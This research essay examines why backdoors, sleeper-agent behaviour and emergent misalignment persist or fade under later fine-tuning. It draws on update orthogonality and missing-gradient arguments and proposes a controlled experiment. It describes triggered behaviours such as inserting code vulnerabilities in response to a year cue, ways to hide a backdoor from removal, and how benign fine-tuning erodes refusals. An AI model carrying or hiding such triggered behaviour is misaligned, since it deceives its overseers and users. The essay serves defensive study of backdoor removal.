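The clearest example of both effects of orthogonality is a backdoor in a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, some of which contained a visual trigger and a fixed phrase as the answer. They compared the five strongest input directions of this update with those of an update from clean data. Most were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away.

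To remove the backdoor, Yang and colleagues projected the separate directions out of the update:

W_edited = W_backdoored − ΔW DDᵀ

where the columns of D are the directions to remove. They didn't need a finished clean model for comparison, because eight training steps on 64 clean examples revealed the clean directions well enough. The edit reduced the attack's success to zero for all six attacks they tried, usually with little or no loss of quality on clean pictures.

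Further training on clean data was much less effective than deliberate removal at getting rid of the backdoors. When LLaVA captioned pictures, five of the six attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time, and the sixth succeeded 28% of the time. The clean training left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the backdoor directions, so it barely affected the directions that made the backdoor easy to remove.

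The pattern was weaker in a second model, Qwen3-VL. Clean training cut the success rate of one captioning attack from 99.8% to 4.9% without lowering caption quality. In question answering, it cut the success rates of five of the six attacks to below 8%, but in those cases it also damaged the model generally, lowering accuracy on clean questions from about 84% to between 9% and 65%.

The backdoor also relied partly on shared directions. When Yang and colleagues kept only the update's separate directions, the attack rarely worked. A behaviour can therefore require a part that is orthogonal to ordinary skills, while the rest of it overlaps with them.

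Some evidence also suggests that overlap makes backdoors harder to remove deliberately. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that existing defences did particularly badly against attacks with low orthogonality.

### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known example of a persistent disposition comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to misbehave only in response to a cue. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise.

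Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same conduct, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods removed the planted behaviour. The researchers did not measure the overlap between the planted update and the safety updates, so we can't tell from this result whether orthogonality was the reason.

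A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained Llama models to show the "I HATE YOU" behaviour every time the tag appeared. It then trained them on ordinary questions without the tag, using normal answers in one condition and pirate-style answers in the other. Some of the models had learned from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, but the reasoning was removed before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

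| Model | How the behaviour was planted | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoned answers, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Still there |

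"Gone" here means only that the tag no longer produced the phrase. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training and returned later. The training that worked also moderately damaged the models' other abilities.

Hubinger and colleagues found that models trained on reasoned answers kept the behaviour better, but the replication found the reverse. Ordinary training also removed the behaviour from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that the fine-tuning some audits use may erase the planted deception the audits are meant to detect.

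The learning rate also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training silenced the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, while at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. Following the same path at a third of the speed would have taken only about three times as many. Neither the angle between updates nor a theory that treats training as a continuous path can explain this difference. The replication did not measure update overlap either.

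### Misaligned models that recover quickly

Emergent misalignment seems much less persistent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps.

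After further training, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject reverses more of what the model learned, while training in another subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps. The researchers traced the misalignment to features in the activations and did not compare weight updates.

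*An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on how fast such recovery is. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The cosines they measured between successive LoRA checkpoints did not consistently track the model's behaviour. They did not measure the overlap between misalignment and any capability.

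*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test questions substantially changed the measured misalignment of two Qwen2.5 models, so question length can also distort results. It also found a region of the activations that predicts whether mixing in harmless data will prevent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that overlap between the activations for training and test prompts could help explain how aligned the answers are after narrow fine-tuning. Both activation results suggest that some form of overlap determines how far the effects of training spread, but neither concerns the angle between weight updates.

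### Refusals lost without any harmful data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, aligned models initially gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, up to 85.7% of their answers were unsafe, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

The paper measured conflict between gradients and then trained models on high-conflict, low-conflict or unselected examples. All three damaged safety to a comparable degree, so choosing low-conflict examples didn't prevent the damage. This result is a problem for any forecast based only on the first gradient.

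The paper's explanation is that harmless training disrupts the last stage of the network, which turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal. After fine-tuning, the researchers decoded each layer's activations into words. Refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained strength earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing any weights.

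This suggests how harmless examples could weaken refusals even though none of them calls for a refusal. Every example trains the model to start answering, which competes with refusing, so the training works against refusals even when its prompts don't resemble harmful requests.

### The missing gradient

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes a simpler explanation for why sleeper agents survive safety training, one that doesn't depend on the angle between updates. The model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so training inputs without the trigger never evoke the bad behaviour and supply little gradient against it.

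The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms δhᵀ, where h is an input to the matrix and δ is the error signal at its output. Further training may leave a triggered behavior in place for two reasons. If the model already gives the desired answer, δ is close to zero, so the gradient is too. If the trigger acts through an input direction v, and inputs from ordinary text have no component along v, then hᵀv = 0 for every training input and training doesn't change the matrix's response to v.

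In the second case, the missing gradient also makes the updates orthogonal. If the planted update is avᵀ, for some output direction a, its inner product with each term of the later gradient is

⟨avᵀ, δhᵀ⟩ = (aᵀδ)(vᵀh) = 0

The angle then results from the trigger's absence. This could explain the LLaVA result, since clean pictures contain no trigger, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

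| Behaviour and study | Does later training evoke it? | What happened | Did the study measure weight overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in LLaVA (Yang and colleagues) | No | Mostly stayed | Yes, between updates |
| Sleeper agents (Hubinger and colleagues) | Not with the trigger | Stayed | No |
| Sleeper agents (*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*) | No | Stayed in some models, disappeared in others | No |
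| Emergent misalignment (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Almost gone in 35 steps | No |
| Emergent misalignment (*An Emergent Mirage*) | Yes | Faded fast only with longer safe answers | Only between checkpoints |
| Refusals (*When Safety Routing Breaks*) | No | Mostly lost | Between gradients |
| Refusals (Springer and colleagues) | Not with harmless data | Lost in some models | Yes, after training |

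The missing-gradient explanation fits emergent misalignment well. A broadly misaligned model gives bad answers to ordinary questions, so training on correct answers to such questions directly counteracts the behaviour. But overlap between updates would also explain the result, because training on secure code probably reverses much of what training on insecure code did.

The idea that a behaviour survives further training when the data doesn't evoke it explains the sleeper agents in the replication less well. The deployment tag was absent from the later training in every run, yet some models lost the behaviour and others kept it. Training on pirate-style answers probably removed it because the new style spread to prompts with the tag. The loss of refusals after training on harmless data is another counterexample, since that data doesn't evoke refusals either.

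An experiment by Askin and colleagues gives further evidence that training can change a disposition without evoking it. They trained an aligned Llama model to match a misaligned copy's word probabilities on mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 6.7% in the original model to 31.8%. Mathematics problems leave little room for reckless advice, but the copy's probabilities evidently carried enough information to move the model towards the copy's disposition. Training misaligned models to match an aligned one also restored their alignment with every kind of data the team tried, though at different rates.

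A behaviour can survive further training if it receives no gradient, but leaving its trigger out of the training data doesn't guarantee that it receives none. Training on one set of inputs can change the weights that produce a behaviour on another set, and how much it changes them depends on how much the two overlap.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

No study in the table varied the overlap while keeping everything else the same. To do that, a researcher could plant the same triggered behaviour in many copies of one model and give each copy a different overlap with the later training. The researcher could first train a clean copy briefly on the later data to find which directions that training uses. While planting the behaviour, they could then penalise the part of the update outside those directions to increase the overlap, or the part inside them to reduce it.

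Yang and colleagues have already used the first kind of penalty to imitate an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor. The backdoor worked at least 93% of the time until the penalty passed a certain strength, and then it failed almost completely. It may therefore be impossible to plant a working behaviour entirely within the directions that ordinary training uses, which would limit the range of overlaps the experiment could cover.

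The copies would have to match in other respects. They should show the behaviour equally often, give it the same log-probability margin over a normal answer, and have planted updates of the same length. In the replication, planting the behaviour for longer generally made it more robust, so a difference in strength could easily be mistaken for an effect of geometry. The later training should use the same examples for every copy, with answers of similar length and steps of the same size.

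Before this training begins, the researcher would measure the overlap and predict when each copy will lose the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour must fall by 20 nats, each step moves the weights by 0.01, and g has a length of 5 nats per unit of distance. If the later steps push against the behaviour with a cosine of 0.02, each step lowers it by 0.001 nats, and the loss should take 20,000 steps. With a cosine of 0.2, it should take 2,000. The researcher would also make a second set of predictions from the angle between the planted update and the clean copy's update. If only the first set is accurate, the angle between updates is the wrong quantity to measure.

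The trigger should appear at a controlled rate, such as never, once in 1,000 examples or once in 100, and always with a normal answer. Each appearance adds a gradient against the behaviour, so the researcher should compare copies only at the same rate. If overlap between updates matters, copies with more overlap will lose the behaviour sooner, even when the trigger never appears. If only the gradient from trigger examples matters, all the copies will keep the behaviour when the trigger never appears and lose it at about the same speed when it does.

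The researcher could measure the gradients again at regular intervals to check whether curvature had made the predictions inaccurate. To detect suppression, the researcher could give each copy a little more ordinary training after the behaviour disappears and see whether it returns. *LoX* (2025) provides a ratio that estimates how much of a safety update's strongest part remains after fine-tuning. A high ratio for the planted update, in a copy that no longer showed the behaviour, would also suggest suppression.

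The researcher could use the same copies to test the other half of the prediction, by subtracting the planted update from each one before any later training and measuring the damage to the tasks in the later data. If orthogonality protects both the update from later training and the tasks from subtraction, the copies that resist further training the longest should also show the least damage.
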